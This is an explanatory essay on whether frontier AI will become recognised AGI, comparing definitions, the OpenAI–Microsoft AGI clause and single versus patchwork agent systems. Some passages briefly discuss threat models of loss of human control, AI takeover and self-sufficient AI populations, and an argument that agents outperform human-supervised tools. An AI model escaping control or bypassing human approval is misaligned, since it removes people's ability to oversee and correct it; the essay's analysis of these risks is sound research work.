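# Whether frontier AI will become recognisable AGI, and whether the feared disruptions will happen

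## The two questions and where AI stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Researchers have argued for decades about whether it can be built, and since about 2023 some have argued that it already exists. A second dispute is about whether advanced AI will put large numbers of people out of work, corrupt politics, make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, or escape human control.

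Whether AGI will arrive as something people can identify and agree on is a separate question from whether the predicted disruptions will happen, though people often assume that the disruptions will follow once AGI arrives. Everyone might agree that a certain system is AGI while the economy still takes twenty years to absorb it, or a system that nobody would call general might help someone shut down a power grid.

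### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and agents at a given time. A system is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. An agent is a model that can also take actions, such as running code, opening web pages and sending messages. The frontier moves quickly. At the end of 2025, four laboratories released major models within 25 days, and each briefly led the standard tests before the next one overtook it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND.

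The definition of AGI above is rough because researchers disagree about which tasks and tests should count and which people AI should be compared with. Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, at which AI would be far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

Transformative AI is a different sort of term, because it refers to an effect on the world and leaves open what the system is like. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave three ways to qualify:

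- AI does everything human scientists would do to develop some other technology, and that technology then drives the change.
- AI can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that consists mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the change itself.

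A system could meet the first or third condition while lacking most human abilities. Karnofsky's example is an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up discovery as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but might be useless at everything else.

### Generality and level of ability

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, were "barely articulate" but general, as Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. They would attempt a poem, a recipe or tax advice, often badly.

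*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned the distinction into a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other ranks performance. The bottom row is for things that are not AI, such as calculators. Above it comes "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better), then the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and finally "superhuman", which means better than everyone. A general system must reach a level on most mental tasks to be rated at it, though it may do much better on a few. The paper classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of September 2023 as only "emerging AGI". A system that was both general and superhuman would be superintelligence.

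Two columns for generality may be too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality also comes in degrees, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks, and how varied, a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets their scheme beside the earlier one. If they are right, neither axis has a natural starting line for AGI, and somebody has to choose one. That choice greatly affects when AGI is said to arrive. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who emphasises generality, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Anyone who also requires expert performance will give a much later date.

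### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud warned that if machines could run military production by themselves, two roughly equal powers would each feel pressure to start a build-up before the other did. Gubrud also expected wage labour to "evaporate" as the basis of the economy, with demagogues and displaced populations among the possible results. The first known text to use the term was therefore also a forecast of disruption, which may partly explain why the two questions are so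 hard to separate.

Hardly anyone in AI research picked up the phrase from there. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends in about 2002 to ask for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence", which Goertzel did not love but preferred to the alternatives. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and confirms that he did not know of Gubrud's work. The book came out in 2007, and an annual conference of the same name began the next year.

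At that stage, the people using the phrase were outsiders. AI had been through a slump in the 1990s, and anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked being seen as a "nutcase", as Goertzel put it to Musser. Companies made the idea more respectable. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought for $500 million. OpenAI adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

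The meaning of AGI changed as investment came in. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### What frontier models can do, and who uses them

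By early 2026 frontier models could write software and answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science. One common measure of their ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate, according to Sarma and colleagues. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in remarks reported by Information Age that it can take over a person's computer and work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself but does it faster, and that it still lacks a creative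 spark. Earlier models were better than experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others, and this uneven profile probably persists. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is his prediction rather than a measurement, but it would be easy to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, almost a billion people used AI, at least 700 million of them weekly. In some countries more than half the population used it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below a tenth. These figures are now a year old, so current use is probably higher.

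### The feared disruptions

Warnings about AI seldom include a test, and without one nobody can say later whether they came true. Five fears recur, and each needs its own test.

- Jobs: AI does mental work so cheaply that employers need far fewer people. This has happened if the share of adults in work, or ordinary pay, falls for several years by more than recession or an ageing population explains, and falls furthest in the occupations whose tasks AI can do.
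- Political deception: governments, parties or fraudsters use AI to mislead voters on a large scale. Fake videos in circulation are not enough; investigators would have to show that the deception changed the result of a national vote, or left a large part of the public with a lasting false belief.
- Cyberattack: AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The sign would be a long failure of hospitals, electricity or payments, or losses several times their earlier level, through attacks that the culprits could not have managed without AI.
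- Biological misuse: AI helps people make a weapon that was beyond their own knowledge and skill. A single attack would settle the matter if the inquiry found that the help made the difference.
- Loss of human control: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system that gets loose for a weekend before its operators shut it down falls short of this. One that keeps running despite determined efforts to stop it does not.

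Under looser tests, several of the answers would already be yes. Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their hacking, and in experiments AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. These facts matter as early evidence, but the warnings were about larger disruptions.

An uneventful year is also more informative about some fears than others. Statisticians publish employment figures every month, so a slow decline would eventually show up. There is no such regular measure for biological attacks, and a run of years without an attack is consistent with a small danger, a growing one, or good luck.

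### Four possible outcomes

Here, severe disruption means that at least one of the five feared disruptions has happened. AGI counts as recognised only when rival companies, governments and most independent researchers accept it. OpenAI's September 2026 suggestion that Astra had opened "the AGI era", which outside specialists disputed, does not meet that standard. With these definitions, the two questions have four possible combinations of answers.

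| | Severe disruption | No severe disruption |
|---|---|---|
| AGI recognised | A system can do almost any desk job, rivals and governments agree that it can, and mass lay-offs follow within a few years | Everyone accepts that AGI exists, but law, cost and habit keep most work in human hands for decades |
| AGI not recognised | Uneven or specialised systems cause an epidemic or wreck a job market while experts still argue about the word | AI settles in as a useful, patchy tool, and interest in the question of AGI fades |

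Most people picture the scenario in the top left cell. A laboratory announces a system, competitors match it within months, labour ministries get the same results in their own trials, and firms stop replacing staff who leave. Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and job displacement to become likely once general systems reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because machines could then replace human labour in one industry after another.

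It sounds odder for people to agree that AGI has arrived while its effects come slowly, but there is precedent. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades, according to studies that Sarma and colleagues cite. An AGI might be able to do a doctor's paperwork, diagnosis and prescribing while the law still requires a doctor's signature, the hospital's records still sit in incompatible databases, and patients still ask for a person. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI in general to be absorbed this slowly, a view they call "AI as normal technology". Adoption could be faster than it was for electricity, because software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. But trying a chatbot takes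 much less change than reorganising a firm around one.

Severe disruption could happen without any agreed AGI if a model's abilities were uneven and some of the strongest were dangerous. A model could be excellent at laboratory biology but hopeless at planning a week's work. Nobody would call it general, but it could still give someone who wants to cause harm the expertise they lack. Secrecy could also lead to disruption without agreed AGI. A developer might keep its best system in-house for legal or strategic reasons and use it to great effect while the public debate continues about weaker models. Several frontier laboratories already have safety frameworks that require tighter precautions when a model shows particular dangerous abilities, whether or not it counts as AGI.

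In the bottom right cell, AI does not become recognisable AGI and the feared disruptions do not happen. Progress might stall because of technical limits or a shortage of computing power, credit or public patience, all of which Sarma and colleagues consider plausible. Or the models might keep improving while people prevent the worst uses, which would look much the same from outside.

The world can move from one cell to another, so a prediction about which cell it will be in needs a date. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. The world would then spend fifteen years in the top right cell, at least for jobs, before moving left. Governments could watch employment figures and adjust during those years. They would have less time to respond to biological or cyber risks, because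 a dangerous ability can do damage before the system that has it is widely used.

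## Why definitions of AGI give different answers

To agree that AGI has arrived, companies, governments and researchers would need to measure roughly the same thing. They currently measure at least four different things, and a system can do very well on one and badly on another.

### Four families of definition

The best-known definition of AGI is the economic one in OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous" systems that beat people at "most economically valuable work". Applying it would require a list of paid work, a value for each item, and a fair comparison between the system and the people who now do the work. The charter provides no such list and doesn't say who would judge. It also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, whether physical work such as plumbing counts, or whether the system has to be cheaper than people as well as better. OpenAI's *Our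 vision for the future of AGI* instead defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". By 2024 the company also had a five-level scale that included AI able to do the "work of an organization", as Fortune (2024) reported.

Morris and colleagues, who drew up Google DeepMind's grid of levels, rate systems by breadth and skill. For them, a general system handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive abilities like learning new skills", a phrase quoted in Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. Because this leaves out physical work, a system doesn't have to be able to do plumbing to qualify. Applying the grid requires scores on a broad set of tasks, both from the system and from adults with the relevant skills. The "competent" level, where a system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, is closest to what people have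 usually meant by AGI. But the paper doesn't list the tasks, so the result depends heavily on which ones the test's builder chooses.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Roughly, a system scores higher if it masters harder tasks, or tasks less like its earlier experience, with less initial knowledge and practice. Chollet thinks skill alone is the wrong measure, because a developer can raise it by supplying enough practice data. He also built a test called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The test's designers have to judge which puzzles will be new to a system, which is difficult when companies keep their training data secret. The definition also has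 no pass mark, so it can be used to rank two systems but not to decide whether either is AGI.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass, AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress. The test resembles OpenAI's definition but is stricter in one way, because a job is more than a set of tasks. For example, a receptionist who answers calls perfectly but cannot deal with a flooded lobby has not done the job. Employers would be the natural judges. Nilsson thought human-level AI would mean machines could do most paid tasks, but he did not specify which jobs to sample or how good "acceptable" work must be.

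There are other families, including one that borrows from human intelligence testing and compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten mental domains.

### One system under four definitions

Imagine a system called Clerk, which runs in a data centre and has no body.

- On a set of 100 kinds of mental task, Clerk at least matches the median skilled adult on 80 and reaches the 90th percentile on 45. On 12 it does worse than an untrained person.
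- The tasks at which it beats the people now paid to do them account for 60 percent of the wages for desk work, and 35 percent of all wages.
- It can do the whole job, start to finish, in 15 percent of occupations.
- It works alone for about a day. Then it loses track of the project and a person has to put it right.
- It needs 2,000 examples to learn a new office procedure. A new recruit needs ten.
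- An hour's worth of human work costs $30, which is cheap for a lawyer and expensive for a call-centre worker.

| Definition | Is Clerk AGI? | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Disputed | It wins on most desk work but not on most work | A ruling on whether physical work counts, and on whether a day alone is "highly autonomous" |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, "competent" | It matches the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 tasks | Making the ability to learn new skills compulsory |
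| Chollet | No, on any demanding pass mark | It needs 200 times as many examples as a recruit | Faster learning, even with no gain in any other skill |
| Nilsson | No | It can hold 15 percent of jobs | Longer unsupervised work, and robots |

Clerk's maker and a critic could agree on every fact about Clerk, yet the maker could truthfully call it AGI under the DeepMind levels and the critic could truthfully deny it under Nilsson's test. The DeepMind levels give the only clear yes, but Morris and colleagues treat learning new skills as part of being general, so a strict judge could decide that Clerk isn't AGI on that ground alone.

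Clerk's price of $30 an hour affects none of these verdicts, unless "outperform" in OpenAI's charter includes cost, but it would largely determine how many call centres bought Clerk. Some large surveys do include price, by having AI researchers estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Two attempts at more rigour

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, but Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed reference. People differ in schooling, culture, age and available tools. There is no standard list of tasks on which to average their performance, and no agreed limit on time or help. Majumdar adds that even if people agreed on a typical person, that person would not be general in a formal sense, because people are good mainly at what their surroundings have required.

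Majumdar's remedy is to specify four things before using the word: the family of tasks, how often each task comes up (a probability distribution, μ), how to score it (Π), and the resources allowed (B). The generality of a system A is then its expected score on a task τ drawn from that distribution:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Suppose Clerk scores 0.9 on routine paperwork and 0.3 on unfamiliar procedures, while a typical office worker scores 0.7 on both. Clerk averages 0.78 and beats the office worker if paperwork makes up four-fifths of the tasks, but averages 0.60 and falls behind if it makes up half. They tie when paperwork makes up two-thirds. Majumdar also offers a stricter score, the level a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. If that share is a tenth, Clerk scores 0.3 on either mix, below the office worker's 0.7.

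This is correct, but "human-level" can still be a useful standard. "Fit to drive" has no natural reference point either, and governments responded by writing a driving test. The choice of tasks also matters less as a system's weak points improve. If Clerk's score on unfamiliar procedures rose to 0.8, Clerk would beat the office worker on every mix of tasks, and nobody would have to agree on one. So the missing reference point is a serious problem mainly while AI's abilities are as uneven as they are now.

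Two of Majumdar's other results are easy to read too much into. One is that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If "tiny" means replacing 1 percent of the tasks, an average score between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.01, so only a system within 0.01 of the pass mark could lose that status. Slightly rewording every task is more worrying, because a system might fail many of the reworded versions. The other result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. Tests can still be informative, though. A similar theorem rules out a program that can always tell whether another program will ever crash, yet engineers learn a lot from testing aircraft software.

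Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, accepts that several definitions will go on competing and offers a procedure for choosing between them. The user scores each definition on five criteria for how well it can settle public claims. The user then asks questions about power: who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones tested the procedure on the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the ten-domain definition and Chollet's definition. It could not be settled under the economic definition because evidence that AI was replacing labour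 was lacking.

That result is weaker than it looks. The claim was about performance on tasks, so a performance definition was always likely to suit it, and "many" is easier to satisfy than "most". Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration alone. Another scorer might well disagree, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people still need to try the method. The questions about power are more useful because they often have factual answers, as they do for the best-known contract with terms triggered by AGI.

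### When AGI was a term in a contract

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter did, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's non-profit board, then six people, would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. This exclusion was meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a *Financial Times* report that The Decoder summarised.

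OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had reached AGI, and no outsider had a say. Musk asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence. But by the time the case reached a jury in 2026, it centred on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Information reported that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case".

The two companies had meanwhile agreed on a definition that was easier to measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check profit, but it depends on prices, marketing and competition as well as intelligence, so a narrow product that sold well enough could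 qualify. If Clerk made $8 billion a year, it would take more than twelve years to earn that much, although OpenAI could argue that Clerk qualified sooner because the definition required only the ability to earn it.

The clause caused friction as the models improved. OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop. Under new terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise lapse in 2030. Microsoft's licence to the models would now run through 2032 whether or not they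 were AGI. The companies did not publish the panel's criteria or name its members, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

The panel clause lasted six months. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly affirmed that the definition and the process had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence through 2032 became non-exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

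AGI may have been too vague a term for a contract. In seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft went from the wording of OpenAI's charter to a profit figure, then to a panel without published criteria, and finally to calendar dates. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, had said that claiming an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

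But commercial motives explain most of the final change. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* judged that, for OpenAI, access to more computing power was "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant". Microsoft would also have had good reason to remove even a perfectly precise clause, since any trigger that could cut off its income was a risk. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether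 anyone can define AGI, but better evidence about who controls a definition, since two companies wrote, rewrote and dropped this one in private negotiations.

The change also meant that when OpenAI began to talk of "the AGI era" in September 2026, such a claim no longer affected what it owed Microsoft.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that a better definition would not help, because there is no threshold to define. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which was a milestone because it changed the world at once and nobody could doubt that it had worked. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

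They argue that nobody will see AGI arrive because every kind of definition fails as a signal. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could answer the question. By the time the impact is visible, it is too late to serve as a warning. Definitions based on a system's internals, such as whether it truly understands, are hard to apply because those internals are hard to observe, and developers keep building systems that pass the behavioural tests without the hoped-for understanding. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to optimise for the scores.

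They also don't expect an immediate effect, because they think businesses will take decades to absorb AI. On the dangers, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which people grant by connecting it to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. A more capable system gains no power if its owners keep it under supervision. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

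The point about observation is convincing, and Clerk illustrates it, but the conclusion goes too far. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Microsoft could still have lost a great deal from a declaration of AGI, although only because of a contract. More seriously, the claim that nothing much follows from AGI depends on slow adoption and on companies choosing to keep their systems supervised. Those are predictions about behaviour, which an analysis of definitions can't establish. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for AI that speeds up AI research without limit. They think this is possible, if doubtful, and want early warning of it, but they object that definitions of AGI would not provide that warning.

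That leaves room for narrower milestones, such as the one Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, proposed in January 2026. Cotra was not answering Narayanan and Kapoor, but shares some of their impatience with the term AGI, which Cotra says "practically begs to be watered down". Cotra's alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, make chips from it and construct buildings, so a good chatbot would clearly not qualify. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, and expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd. Cotra considers this an advantage of the milestone,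 because it reveals a disagreement that the word AGI hides.

One of the feared disruptions, AI killing everyone, would have to come after self-sufficiency, because AI systems that couldn't yet maintain their own power supply would destroy themselves too. Reaching this milestone depends on what people have built and deployed as well as on what the models can do, which Narayanan and Kapoor would consider a weakness in using it as a warning. Cotra accepts the dependence, but expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within about two years of its becoming possible, because they are lightly regulated and keen on technology. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly AI will be adopted.

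Full self-sufficiency would come too late to serve as a trigger for action. Cotra concedes that AI might take over while still relying on people for physical work, and that there could be a long period when nobody knows how replaceable the last human workers are. It is more practical to watch the steps towards self-sufficiency. A regulator could record how long a chip factory runs with no staff on site, or how much of the maintenance at a power station is done by robots without human help, and decide in advance what to do when either figure passes a set threshold.

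A specific milestone can still be vague if the people who set it put off defining it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will "define what that means" when the time comes.

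## One general system or many specialised ones

Each definition in the previous section applies to a single system, such as the imaginary Clerk. But an office could get the same work from fifty programs that each do one thing and another that hands out the tasks. Whether anyone would call general ability AGI, or notice when it arrived, depends on the form it takes. It might be one model that does nearly everything, a catalogue of separate services, a network of specialised agents, or an organisation whose members are all general.

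### A catalogue of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. People want a translation, a spacecraft design or a diagnosis, and a different program can supply each one. Developing new programs would be another such service. If AI can build whatever program a client asks for, the collection can eventually handle any task, though no single program can handle them all. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", with "comprehensive" meant as the equivalent of "general" in AGI.

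Drexler explains how a request would reach the right service by picturing tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of the space. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, with similar items near each other. Software could do the same for tasks and send each request to the nearest service. Gaps between tiles represent tasks that no service can do yet.

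Drexler expects this arrangement mainly because specialisation has practical advantages. A chemical company gains little from merging its organic chemistry with its accounts, since they draw on different knowledge. AI research also divides into jobs such as designing chips and developing training algorithms. None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. A single agent with every ability would also be harder to build and control. With separate services, engineers can test each part and have one program check another.

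In Drexler's view, AGI has no arrival date, because specialised services gradually come to cover the full range of tasks. But he did not think these services rule out a single general agent. Advanced services would make one easier to build, and he thought somebody would probably build one "unless actively prevented".

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a Google DeepMind team, updates the idea for an internet full of AI agents. It describes patchwork AGI, in which a network of specialised agents has general capability though no single agent does.

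Specialisation starts with agents that are good at different things. Developers give them different tools and surround the model with software that guides it through a particular kind of work, which can make it worse at other kinds. Prices also encourage specialisation, since few businesses will pay for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

The agents then need a common way to communicate. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 agents, and nobody will write custom code for every pair. With a shared protocol, each agent needs only one connection. Two such protocols are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass work to one another.

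Once agents can communicate, they can delegate. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, agent A has to produce a financial analysis that none of the agents could produce alone. It asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and A combines the results into a report.

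A single frontier agent can now search, read filings and run code, so this particular report no longer needs a team. The same process could still matter for harder work. If the network as a whole could do nearly everything people can do, it would be generally intelligent, though Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this form a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. A network that included people hired for narrow jobs, such as physical work, would still count in a weaker sense as long as the software set the objectives.

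### Transaction costs and an unnoticed threshold

How much agents delegate depends on transaction costs, the costs of finding another agent, connecting to it, briefing it and checking its work. Suppose a general agent can do a job for $5 and a specialist can do it for $2. If handing the job over costs $4, the general agent should keep it. If a new standard cuts that cost to 50 cents, delegating is cheaper. The same standard would lower the cost of delegating millions of other jobs, so a sparse network of agents could quickly become dense even if no model improved. Tomašev and colleagues worry that adoption could then outpace safety measures. If costs stay high, they expect the network to remain sparse and any collective general intelligence to come later.

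General ability might emerge from a group of specialised systems without anyone noticing. A laboratory can test its own model before release, but nobody has the job of testing one company's research agent together with another's spreadsheet agent and a third's ordering system. Each might look narrow alone. The group's abilities could grow one skill at a time, or jump when somebody released better software for dividing up tasks.

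Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. A regulator could do this only if rival companies handed over records of the traffic between their agents. Even then, a patchwork of agents might do most desk work for years without becoming recognised AGI in the sense used here, because rivals and governments would have no single product to judge.

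### Reliability over many steps

Every time one agent delegates to another, something can go wrong. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A checker that repairs four in five failures cuts each step's failure rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the whole job then succeeds about 90 percent of the time. With a hundred steps, the success rate is 0.6 percent without the checker and 37 percent with it.

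These figures assume that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. That is probably false for agents that run on the same model, because they share blind spots. Shared blind spots could raise the success rate. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the job would succeed 95 percent of the time. But a checker with the same blind spots as the workers would miss more of their failures. If it repaired only one failure in five, the success rate of the ten-step job would rise from 60 percent to 66. A patchwork therefore needs checkers that make different mistakes from the workers, or tasks whose results a computer can verify mechanically.

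### The case for a single system

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2. At that time, translating a sentence and recognising a face took separate networks. General models have since replaced many specialised ones, although in 2019 it seemed natural to expect that different tasks would keep needing different networks. One model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, which weakens the argument that combining many abilities makes a system harder to build.

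Cost helps explain the change. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each job, while a specialist model costs $50 million to build from scratch. The general model is cheaper overall once there are at least 21 jobs. Each further job then adds $1 million instead of $50 million, so automation could spread much faster than if every job needed its own model.

Defenders of specialisation can reply that a general model is expensive to run. Once a company has adapted one to a job, it has good reason to shrink the model and drop abilities that the job doesn't need. Many specialised services might therefore come from a few general models. They would also inherit those models' flaws, which would make them less reliable at catching each other's mistakes.

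Another argument for specialists is mathematical. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model trained on many tasks has to compromise between them. In their analysis, the single model's error falls with the number of training examples N roughly as N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together. For K specialists, the error falls as K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number needed for the most complex single task. If D is 20, d is 5 and K is 10, then with 10 billion examples the single model's error is 0.32 and the specialists' is 0.10. With only 100,000 examples, the specialists do worse, with an error of 1.0 compared with 0.56 for the single model.

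The proof makes the generous assumptions that tasks separate cleanly and that every request reaches the right specialist. More importantly, Liao and colleagues give the specialists the structure of the problem in advance and assume that the single model cannot discover it. But large models seem to find a lot of structure, and what they learn from one task often helps with another. A single model can also divide the work internally. Drexler himself describes a translation system that was one system from the outside but had a manager network that sent sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. These specialised during training without anyone assigning them topics.

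Another argument for the single system is that requiring a person to make the decisions can limit what AI achieves. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares a tool, which advises a person who then decides, with an agent, which acts. Waiting for a person slows decisions down. If human approval takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human players at first improved on the computer's choices, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly losing them games.

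Gwern adds that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow adoption, but thinks the pressure to use agents will persist.

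That pressure is real, but it favours autonomy more than breadth. An agent that books freight without human approval is autonomous but still narrow. Drexler's catalogue includes such agents, with limited tasks, and a patchwork of specialised systems consists almost entirely of them. Work that is hard to divide is a stronger argument for breadth. In running a company, for example, a decision about hiring may depend on a lawsuit, a product delay and a quarrel between two managers.

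### Organisations of general agents

The choice between one system and many may remain after AGI arrives. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, considers whether a group of agents could be superintelligent if each already matches the median person on most mental tasks. To qualify, the group would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

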